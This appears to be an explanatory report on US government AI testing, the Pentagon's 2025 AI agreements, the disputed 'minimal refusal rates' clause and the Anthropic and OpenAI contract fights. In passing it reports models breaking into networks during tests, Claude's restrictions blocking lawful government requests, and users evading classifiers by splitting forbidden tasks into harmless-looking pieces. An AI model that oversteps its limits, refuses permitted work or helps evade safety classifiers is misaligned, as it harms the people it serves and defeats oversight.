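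Others see benefits in the move. Staff with direct access to the White House may find it easier to report a dangerous result to someone who can act on it. The centre might also get more than its current $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Unstable leadership has weakened it further. In April, its director lost the job within days of being hired. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

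### Arguments for secrecy, and some alternatives

The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where the government crashes cars, shares the data and sets national standards. The comparison has limits because, unlike a crash-test rating, a detailed report on an AI model might help someone cause harm. If CAISI described prompts that got a model to write working attack code, readers could use them until the company fixed the weakness. Criminals could use even a single score to choose which model to try first.

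Security researchers have long faced a similar problem with ordinary software, and they usually report a flaw to the company privately, wait for a fix, and then publish. CAISI could do the same, and leave out the prompts. The UK's experience suggests some disclosure is possible even for very capable models. In April 2026, UK AISI published an evaluation of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of that ability.

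CAISI evidently does not consider every report of dangerous abilities too dangerous to publish, which also weakens the argument that danger justifies withholding results. It published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability even though anyone can download the model and nobody can recall it. A report on a closed American model would usually carry less risk, because the developer can still add safeguards or cut off users. However, the case for warning defenders may be stronger for GLM-5.3, since they can't rely on the developer to block attacks.

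Companies also need to protect trade secrets. A pre-release test can expose a product's launch date, its unannounced features and the design of its safeguards. This is a good reason to keep results confidential before launch, but a weaker one afterwards, when any customer can run similar tests and publish the scores. Results from versions with weakened safeguards are more sensitive, because customers can't reproduce them. CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for analysing data without seeing it. Such tools might eventually let outside researchers check a result without access to the model or the test questions.

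Another concern is that developers will train their models on published test questions. If CAISI published 100 chemistry questions, a model trained on the answers could score 95 without understanding much chemistry. NIST reported that in CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on some tests missing from DeepSeek's own report than its results on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks had suggested. These tests included a software engineering test that CAISI had kept private. DeepSeek may simply have chosen tests on which its model did well, but keeping questions private also guards against training on the answers.

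However, CAISI published the names of those tests and the model's results without revealing the private questions. The risk of teaching to the test is therefore a reason to hide the questions, not the scores. NIST took a similar approach in July, when it introduced a platform that grades models on exclusive data, according to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Outside partners can also publish tests. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

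The hardest objection to answer is that companies might stop taking part. The agreements are voluntary, and a developer that expects an embarrassing report could withhold its next model. Government evaluators and the public would then know less. Anthropic and OpenAI stayed after the 2024 reports, and OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI the week before news of the pause. But those reports concerned much weaker models. A finding that a new flagship model could break into banks would harm its developer far more. Agreeing in advance on what to publish, with the same terms for every company, might reduce the risk, because no developer would face worse publicity than its rivals for cooperating.

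Each form of partial disclosure has drawbacks. If a summary reports "no severe risk", the test may simply have been too easy, and readers can't tell without seeing the methods. If CAISI delays a report by six months, customers may have moved on to a newer model. If it publishes a method without results, customers can't use it to learn about the risks of a particular product. CAISI could at least list the models it has tested once they are on sale, with the dates and broad subjects of the tests. This would let outsiders check the claim of more than 40 evaluations without revealing what any model can do.

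### What companies disclose

Companies themselves publish some information about government tests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the two bodies tested its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for spotting and blocking jailbreaks. They tested several versions before Anthropic released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and their findings helped the company strengthen the system. OpenAI gave examples of joint attempts to break its safeguards against biological misuse, and of tests for security problems in whole products.

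These accounts are useful because they come from people who saw the results and made the fixes, but they are also selective. A company that fixed three of five reported weaknesses could write truthfully about those three and omit the others. There may be a good security reason to omit an unfixed weakness, but the omission still gives the reader too favourable a picture. When a company's report on a new model does not mention a government test, the reader can't tell whether CAISI found nothing, found something embarrassing or never tested the model.

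Company accounts are also hard to compare. One developer may describe tests of its filters and another tests of a finished product, so readers can't tell which model did better. CAISI could make comparison easier by publishing its own results in a common format, as it does when it compares a Chinese model with American ones. A company that misdescribed a test would then also be more likely to be contradicted.

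For now, some of the most useful government information about how new American models behave comes from Britain. UK AISI published its own report on the July tests in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI acted against real people and organisations. Its reports could come out later if developers grant the US request to let American testers go first.

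## What did the Pentagon agree with the four AI companies in 2025?

In June and July 2025, the Pentagon signed prototype agreements with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, each worth up to $200 million over two years, but it initially committed only about $2 million to each company. The companies agreed to build AI tools for military use, advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and forecast the risks of coming models. The Intercept obtained much of the paperwork, heavily redacted, through a lawsuit. One document describes OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was only a draft, but the Pentagon does not appear to have released the final version.

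### The awards and the $200 million ceiling

OpenAI received the first award, in June 2025. An official at CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, told Breaking Defense (2025) that OpenAI would "prototype agentic workflows", in which a model carries out a series of routine tasks with little supervision. The official said partnerships with other frontier companies would follow within weeks. On 14 July, CDAO announced all four awards. It said its policy was "commercial-first", meaning that the Pentagon would adapt technology from the commercial market.

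Some accounts presented the $200 million ceiling as the contract price. The Washington Times reported that OpenAI had "scored a $200 million contract", though it also quoted the company's reference to a ceiling. Google's announcement, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025), mentioned the ceiling in the text but not in the headline.

The Pentagon must legally commit, or "obligate", money before it can pay for work, whatever the contract's ceiling. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists an obligation of $1,999,998 for each of that day's three awards, and OpenAI's award began with the same amount. The Pentagon therefore committed just under $8 million of a possible $800 million across the four awards, or 1%.

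| Company | Agreement number | Ceiling | Obligated at award | End date in public records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | HQ0883-25-9-0012 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | June 2027, extended from June 2026 |
| Google | HQ0883-25-9-0013 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | July 2027 |
| Anthropic | HQ0883-25-9-0014 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | July 2027, before its reported cancellation |
| xAI (apparently as AIQ Phase LLC) | HQ0883-25-9-0015 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | July 2026 (estimate at award) |

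The notice does not name xAI, but AIQ Phase LLC is probably the company's contracting entity, since CDAO announced xAI's award on the same day and the notice lists no other candidate. The notice also gives an estimated completion date of July 2026, after one year of work, whereas Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years. The July 2026 date may cover only the first funded stage.

HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of federal award data, shows that by 31 March 2026 the Pentagon had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year and raised its value by one dollar. A month earlier, OpenAI had agreed to supply models for classified networks. Either the classified work brought no new money under this agreement, or the money does not appear in the public record. The equivalent records for Google and Anthropic date from August 2025, so they don't cover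 anything either company received later.

The Pentagon can also pay the same company through other agreements. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that OpenAI's largest publicly recorded federal payout came from US Cyber Command. That training contract was worth only $3.5 million, but the command obligated all of it, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*. Public records therefore show more money going to OpenAI under this contract than under its better-known $200 million one.

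The difference between a contract's ceiling and its actual payments also affects how much leverage the Pentagon had over Anthropic. When the two fell out in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had lost a $200 million contract, but judged the loss modest for a company expecting at least $18 billion in revenue that year. The direct loss was even smaller if the Pentagon had obligated only the first $2 million. Fortune saw a larger threat, which was that other businesses might have to stop using Anthropic's technology.

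It is unclear what safety checks the Pentagon made before the awards. DefenseScoop asked CDAO whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models, and reported that the office was not fully transparent in its response. Anthropic and OpenAI already had testing agreements with the Commerce Department's centre, but Google and xAI had no announced agreement until May 2026.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, saw this as a serious gap. In the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf accepted that some experimental contracts might not need testing or risk assessments, but considered them necessary here because the Pentagon had announced that these models would address "critical national security challenges". Khlaaf also argued that commercial models pose a greater safety and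 security threat than models built for military use.

### What the companies and the Pentagon exchange

According to The Intercept, the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Possible uses range from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". The Intercept sued for the contracts under FOIA with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which has posted the documents online. They run to more than 400 pages and cover the original agreements and later amendments.

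The Pentagon said in public notices that the prototypes were for "warfighting and enterprise domains", but OpenAI emphasised administrative work when it announced its award. None of the announcements detailed what information the Pentagon and the companies would share with each other. All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision, and other clauses cover training and joint exercises.

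| Subject | What the companies may receive | What the companies agreed to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Models and tests | Benchmark datasets for military uses | Access to their best language models; briefings on how models perform |
| Strategy | Pentagon plans for adopting AI | Feedback on those plans |
| Threats and risks | Briefings on military missions and threats | Forecasts of risks from coming models; from Google, briefings on how adversaries use AI |
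| Training | | Seminars, case studies and tabletop exercises |

The benchmark datasets could help a developer find and fix weaknesses that a public benchmark would be unlikely to reveal. For example, if the Pentagon had 1,000 intelligence reports, each with a summary by an experienced analyst, a company could run its model on the reports, find that it often confused two militia groups, and train it to tell them apart. The Intercept's account does not establish which datasets the companies received, or whether they could use them in products for other customers. But Anthropic said it would build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", so at least one company expected to train on military material as well as test with it.

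The companies' advice on strategy creates a conflict of interest, because they can profit from what they recommend. Under its agreement, Google is to "inform" Pentagon strategy on frontier AI, and all four companies were to give feedback to help the military adopt AI on a larger scale. If Pentagon planners were choosing between a simple database and an AI agent for tracking spare parts, for example, an AI developer would have a reason to favour the agent.

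Still, the Pentagon would struggle to plan well without talking to suppliers, who know what their models can do and which features are coming. Consulting four rivals also gives it some protection against self-interested advice, because Google has no reason to recommend depending on OpenAI. That protection is weaker when deciding how much AI the military should buy, since all four companies gain from a larger market.

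In the tabletop exercises, company engineers and policy experts talk through imaginary events with Pentagon staff. They might discuss what to do if an enemy fed false reports to an AI system that routes supply convoys. Such an exercise can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to switch the system off, but it can't measure how often the system would be fooled.

Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of machine learning, told The Intercept that the documents appeared to be the first to spell out this collaboration. She argued that such close cooperation casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on military use. The contracts mention "autonomous systems" as an area for refining models, while Anthropic and OpenAI have spoken of firm limits on autonomous weapons. However, an autonomous system could be an unarmed supply truck,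 so the phrase alone does not prove that the companies broke their own limits.

### Who forecasts the risks?

Under the agreements, the companies are to take part in "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to help the Pentagon anticipate dangers from the next generation of models. The reason given in the contracts is that the companies have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of coming technology. The stated aims are to avoid strategic surprise and reduce the risks.

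In 2025, Anthropic described this work more narrowly, as helping defence experts "anticipate and mitigate potential adversarial uses of AI". How an enemy might use AI is a different question from how Anthropic's own product might fail. The contract language quoted by The Intercept, which refers to risks from future "frontier AI models or features", is broad enough to include both. Unless a redacted passage prevents it, a company could therefore meet the requirement with a long report on Chinese hackers and a short one on its own model's errors.

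Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, called the arrangement "very concerning". Khlaaf's objections, as reported by The Intercept, are that:

- the companies' forecasts so far contain little evidence;
- they emphasise risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence;
- letting companies report on the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest;
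- decisions about life-or-death risks belong to democratic institutions, which should rely on independent assessments.

The last objection develops an argument that Khlaaf and Myers West made in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a few months before the awards. A risk threshold is the amount of risk a society is willing to accept. They trace the use of such thresholds to the Cold War, when early risk analyses for nuclear systems helped establish thresholds that still apply to defence systems. Governments have not agreed on equivalent thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap with tolerances skewed by talk of an arms race.

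The companies' forecasts may still be useful to the Pentagon, because a developer may learn about a dangerous ability months before anyone outside the company can test for it. Companies also sometimes report embarrassing facts. Khlaaf doubted that the companies were fit to design safeguards because OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into other companies' networks during tests, but the public learned of those incidents because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them.

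Company forecasts are much safer to use when someone can check them. If a company predicted that its next model would rarely invent facts in intelligence summaries, the Pentagon could have independent testers check the model against that forecast. The Intercept's report mentions no clause that requires such a check or involves the Commerce Department's testing centre. Such a clause may be redacted, or the Pentagon may check forecasts in some other way.

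OpenAI was the only one of the four companies to comment to The Intercept on its contract. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company's tools support "legitimate national security work" and refuse uses that cross the limits it has published and included in its signed agreement. He said OpenAI would keep working with the Pentagon to make sure its tools were "deployed responsibly and safely". His comments did not address Khlaaf's point about who should assess the risks.

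### What the tests are for

Several parts of the documents concern testing. Besides the benchmark datasets and performance briefings, all four contracts describe the "iterative refinement" of models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. A later OpenAI document lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement" of special models among the company's required deliverables.

These tests mainly serve the buyer, who wants a useful product, and the seller, who wants to improve it. The Commerce Department's evaluators look for abilities that could harm the public, such as hacking, but a military tester may want a model to have more of those abilities. If a model broke into 60 of 100 practice networks, the Commerce Department might see that as a warning, while a military cyber unit might ask the company to raise the score to 80.

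Usefulness and safety sometimes overlap. A model that mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier is both a poor product and a danger to civilians, so a customer has strong reason to find the fault. The customer has less reason to look for harms to other people. For example, a model that is very good at tracking protesters could get full marks on a test of usefulness.

The OpenAI document lists testing among the company's own deliverables, although Pentagon staff may take part or run separate tests. The Intercept does not report a minimum score, a duty to publish results or a rule that a failed test stops deployment. The documents therefore show that the parties planned to test the models, but not that the results could block their use.

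### Later amendments and redactions

Versions of the agreements from after July 2025 list additional deliverables, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The Pentagon was also moving beyond prototypes. It launched its GenAI.mil portal in December 2025, according to DefenseScoop, and in early 2026 it sought amendments to put the four companies' models on classified networks.

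Anthropic refused to sign without contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a "supply chain risk" and banned its services from government use. A federal judge overturned that decision in August 2026, but the litigation has continued. In October, a bipartisan group of former US officials asked a federal appeals court to reconsider a ruling in the dispute, saying the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

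OpenAI signed its classified-network amendment on 27 February 2026. One readable clause lets the company place its engineers inside the military to help staff set up and use its models. They can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* also mentions these engineers, and adds that safety and alignment researchers with security clearances will be "in the loop". The researchers might notice a problem that a distant supplier would miss, but the phrase does not establish whether they can stop a use they consider unsafe.

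A section of the amendment called "System Oversight" might settle that question, but the government redacted the entire section. Judging by its title, it could give OpenAI a right to inspect how the military uses its models, or it could give the Pentagon sole control.

The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received about Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because the government had not yet released their classified-network agreements, which may contain a similar section.

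The released pages therefore address only part of the complaint in the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), sent two months before The Intercept published the pages. Warren wrote that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" against misuse. The pages describe the partnership in some detail, but the section on oversight is among those the public cannot read.

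### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The most disputed document is modification P00003, an amendment that expanded OpenAI's prototype agreement. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) gives this order of events:

1. The released text of P00003 requires the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". It defines these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates".
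2. On 6 February 2026, OpenAI and the government signed a separate page, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version of P00003.
3. The Intercept's FOIA request asked only for final, signed contracts and told the Pentagon to leave out drafts. None of the documents it received carries a draft label.
4. The Intercept asked the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon whether the text with the clause was final. The lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version.
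5. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
6. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon aide, suggested that the document might be a draft but said he was unsure what it was. He promised a full explanation, then stopped replying.
7. Days later, the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the government would provide the correct one, but gave no date.

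OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the clause. Evans said the document appeared to be an early Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI rejected the language and the Pentagon removed it before signing. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

If the parties signed a version with the phrase on 6 February and replaced it on 27 February, OpenAI's denial would be false, but Bliss's could still be true because the first version would no longer be active. Bliss may not have chosen the word "active" with that possibility in mind.

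According to OpenAI, the Pentagon proposed the language, but it has not been proved that OpenAI accepted it. The signature page shows that OpenAI signed a version of P00003. Because a draft and a final version can carry the same number, OpenAI may have signed a different text from the one The Intercept received.

The lawyer's first confirmation supports The Intercept's reading, and so does officials' release of the text in response to a request for final contracts. But an official could have put the wrong file in the release, and the lawyer could have relied on that official. The timing of the reversal fits either explanation, because a call from OpenAI could have exposed an honest mistake or prompted an attempt to hide an embarrassing clause. Both sides also have interests at stake. OpenAI wants to protect its reputation for safety, and The Intercept is suing OpenAI for using its articles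 to train ChatGPT, a lawsuit it disclosed in its report.

The clause's meaning is also uncertain. Khlaaf said it probably meant "little or no safeguards". The Intercept found that the consumer version of ChatGPT refused to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, and a military customer might want a model that would help. But the Pentagon could also have wanted fewer mistaken refusals. For example, a model with ordinary safeguards might refuse to summarise a report on an enemy's nerve gas stocks because it mentions chemical weapons.

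The released text does not make clear which of these the Pentagon meant. It gives no maximum rate and does not describe the "problem sets" or the requests the model should accept, so nobody could check whether OpenAI had met the requirement.

On either reading, the clause would have made refusals a defect for OpenAI to test for and reduce, and the product would have been a model that rarely refused. The Commerce Department's evaluators also use models with weakened safeguards, but to find out what a model can do before the public gets a safer version.

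OpenAI could also supply such a model without a contract requiring it, so even proof that the parties removed the phrase would not show how the delivered models behave. Anthropic already offered Claude Gov, versions of Claude built for national security customers, so a special military version is not unusual in itself. Its significance depends on which refusals the developer removes.

As of early December 2026, neither the promised "correct document" nor a later release that settles the dispute appears to be public. The 27 February amendment has a section under the same heading about testing and refining OpenAI Mission Models, but the government redacted all of that section's text. If officials release the correct document, the final P00003, with the same redaction, readers still won't be able to check whether the definition changed before OpenAI signed.

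## Who decides which military uses are allowed?

Since January 2026, Pentagon policy has allowed the military to use the AI models it buys for any lawful purpose, whatever the vendor's rules. Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits and lost its military business. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and published a list of limits, but most of them depend on laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets. Once the military is using a model on classified networks, the vendor has few reliable ways to enforce a limit.

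### The January 2026 strategy memo

Defense Secretary Hegseth set the policy in an AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

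A usage policy lists things that customers agree not to do with a model. For example, a company might ban customers from using its model to write propaganda. If the law lets the military write propaganda aimed at enemy soldiers, a contract that allows "any lawful use" lets the military use the model for that. Such a contract removes the company's extra restrictions but does not make anything legal that was illegal before.

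The memo also covers how the Pentagon should choose models. Hegseth named two primary criteria for buying them:

- Benchmarks for "model objectivity", which CDAO had to establish within 90 days, by 9 April.
- Delivery speed, so that the military can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release.

Hegseth used "objectivity" to mean that a model should answer truthfully, without "ideological 'tuning'". The memo does not name a test or a passing score. A critic quoted in R Street's *Tech leader* agreed that military AI needs to be factually accurate, but asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targets. A benchmark can check whether a model knows a missile's range, because there is a right answer, but it can't easily check whether the model is right that an enemy general is bluffing.

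The memo's unclassified text contains no safety benchmark and does not mention CAISI. It lists testing and certification policies among the possible "blockers" to fast adoption, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But he also called for constant experiments in the field that measure how much troops use each system and how much it helps their missions. Those measures are more likely to reveal that a tool is useless than that a popular tool is unsafe.

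### The dispute with Anthropic

The dispute began before the memo, in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic already allowed the military to do things that ordinary customers could not, such as offensive cyber operations. It agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

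Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. That objection might weaken as models improve. It objected to surveillance on the grounds that AI makes possible new kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might buy the location records of a million phones. A small team of analysts could study only a few of the owners, but an AI system could build a profile of every one.

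The Pentagon said that it did not intend to use AI in either way, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026), but it still wanted the right to every lawful use. A senior official objected in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that it was often unclear which uses the two limits covered, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each case with Anthropic or have Claude unexpectedly block some uses. For instance, a ship's defences might have to fire at incoming aircraft faster than a sailor could approve each shot, and the Pentagon and Anthropic could reasonably disagree about whether that is lethal autonomous warfare.

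Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the talks, also objected to how exceptions would work. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get one. A commander under attack might not have time to call. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

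On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would allow the Pentagon to exclude it from sensitive systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In March, he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

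### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. On 27 August, Lin struck down the designation made under an older procurement law, section 3252 of Title 10, and blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and misused a law about sabotage. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the date on the designation. He wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which would be odd if he feared Anthropic would sabotage military systems.

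On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 supply chain security law. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to act after Anthropic refused to change its terms (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority cited the danger that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. It also rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

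The courts also emphasised different facts about the technology. Lin found that the two limits existed only as written terms. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not change a model or shut it down after delivery. The appeals court majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

Both accounts can be true, because a model's training can make it refuse a request even if the developer no longer has access to it. Lin describes a case in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. The Pentagon had a real concern, because an unexpected refusal could be serious in a military operation. But a refusal is weak evidence of a plan to sabotage anything, and testers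 have a chance to find such refusals in advance, since the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before approving it for use.

Neither ruling lets a vendor dictate terms to the military. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The courts disagreed about what else the government may do to a company that refuses its terms. In its latest petition, Anthropic argues that the appeals court ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

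Anthropic filed that petition on 13 October, asking the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems, but civilian agencies have begun buying it again. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision too.

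Even if Anthropic wins, it might not regain its military customers, because the Pentagon could choose not to buy from it. Michael said in September that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other vendors, including everything on the Maven platform, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

### The terms OpenAI published

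OpenAI reached its own deal for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It named three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI published part of the contract the next day. It added two clauses on 2 March, after public criticism. The table summarises the published language.

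| Clause | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and safety protocols | Illegal uses | Who decides whether a use is legal |
| The system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Removing human control that the rules require | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
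| It will not take other high-stakes decisions that need human approval under the same rules | Skipping a required approval | Decisions for which no rule requires approval |
| AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must pass through rigorous testing, under a 2023 Pentagon directive | Deployment without such testing | How well the system must perform |
| Intelligence work must handle private information under named laws and directives | Handling that breaks those rules | Any practice that the rules allow |
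| No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information | Monitoring without limits | Monitoring with some limits |
| No domestic law enforcement, except as the law permits | Unlawful police work by the military | Lawful support for the police |
| Added 2 March: no intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, "consistent with applicable laws" | At least deliberate, unlawful surveillance | Possibly lawful surveillance; information collected incidentally |
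| Added 2 March: the limit covers deliberate tracking, including with commercially acquired personal data | Deliberately tracking Americans with data bought from brokers | Information collected incidentally |

Most of these clauses repeat duties that the Pentagon already had. They could still be useful to OpenAI, because an illegal use would also break the contract and give the company grounds to end it. But the weapons clause is narrower than OpenAI's red line, which rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The clause prohibits this only where another rule requires human control.

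#### "Consistent with applicable laws"

Tillipman notes that this phrase could strengthen or limit the ban on domestic surveillance. It might mean "as the law already requires, the Pentagon will not spy on Americans" or "the Pentagon will not spy on Americans, except where the law allows it". If Pentagon lawyers concluded that analysts may search purchased phone records for Americans who visited a foreign embassy, the first reading would forbid the search and the second would permit it.

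Tillipman thinks the rest of the published text favours the weaker reading, because it defines OpenAI's limits by reference to laws that the Pentagon interprets. A reasonable argument for the stronger reading is that the second added clause expressly covers commercially acquired data. Agencies have often treated buying such data as lawful, so the clause would achieve little if it allowed every lawful purchase. A court might accept that argument, but the Pentagon would decide first, and a court might not hear the case until much later, if at all.

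#### "Intentionally"

The added language covers surveillance only if it is intentional or deliberate. An analyst might ask a model to map the contacts of a suspected foreign spy and get back a list that includes the phone numbers and workplaces of 40 Americans. The analyst was not trying to monitor those people, so the search may comply with the contract, but the government now has their information. Tillipman warns that this qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include foreseeable results like these or sets rules for handling them, and the published language does neither.

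The clause protects "U.S. persons and nationals." In surveillance law, a US person is usually a citizen or permanent resident, so a foreign student in Boston might not be protected.

#### The law "as it exists today"

OpenAI says that its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the limits would still apply if the government later relaxed the rules. For example, if the Pentagon dropped a rule on human control in 2027, it would still have to follow that rule when using OpenAI's models.

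However, the published clauses contain little to support this. Only one cites a dated version of a policy, the weapons directive of 25 January 2023, in its sentence about testing. The other references are to "applicable law" or "Department policy", which could easily mean whatever rules are in force at the time. The year in a name such as "FISA Act of 1978" is just part of how people refer to the law, which Congress has amended many times. An unpublished part of the contract may fix the date more clearly.

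OpenAI also said the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the services without a new agreement. The clauses OpenAI quoted do not include this promise, so it could be a binding term or only an assurance given during the talks.

### How could a vendor enforce a limit?

A vendor that suspects the military of breaking its terms could seek a remedy under the contract, end the contract, or rely on technical controls that block the use, but each option has serious weaknesses.

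A contract remedy usually comes too late, because the vendor generally has to keep working during an ordinary contract dispute, and an other transaction (OT) agreement may offer no better procedure. The vendor must also find out about the breach, and Anthropic could not have checked the military's prompts for one because it had no access to them. Even a vendor that wins may recover very little, because the main harm can fall on people who are not parties to the contract, as it would if the military used a model to spy on 1,000 Americans.

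OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms. But termination can't undo a use that has already happened, and to stop one use, the vendor has to withdraw all its services. The government may also refuse to accept the withdrawal. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that military commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. When Trump ordered the six-month phase-out, he also threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not cooperate.

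Threatening to terminate a contract therefore gives almost any vendor little leverage. The military can let the vendor leave with little harm if the model is easy to replace, but if the military depends on the model, the government has a strong reason to stop the vendor from leaving.

Technical controls are more promising because they can stop a use before it happens. OpenAI says it keeps full control of its "safety stack", the filters, monitoring and other safeguards around its models. It says it provides the models only through the cloud and can update its classifiers, the programs that detect forbidden requests. According to the company, these arrangements will let it verify for itself that nobody has crossed its red lines.

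The stack could still fail in several ways:

- **The Pentagon may demand that it be changed.** The contract allows all lawful purposes, so if a filter blocks a lawful request, it is unclear which term prevails. Tillipman thinks Hegseth's memo can reasonably be read as opposing technical restrictions as well as contractual ones.
- **The controls may not recognise the purpose of a request.** An officer who asks a model to match names to home addresses could be planning a recruitment drive or compiling a watch list. Staff could also split a forbidden task into ten harmless-looking ones.
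- **Cloud-only access may not keep a model out of lethal decisions.** OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. That is convincing for a drone that must operate without a connection, but less so for one with a reliable data link. Models can also influence strikes from a distance. According to the Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, Claude was generating proposed targets in the Iran campaign through Maven.
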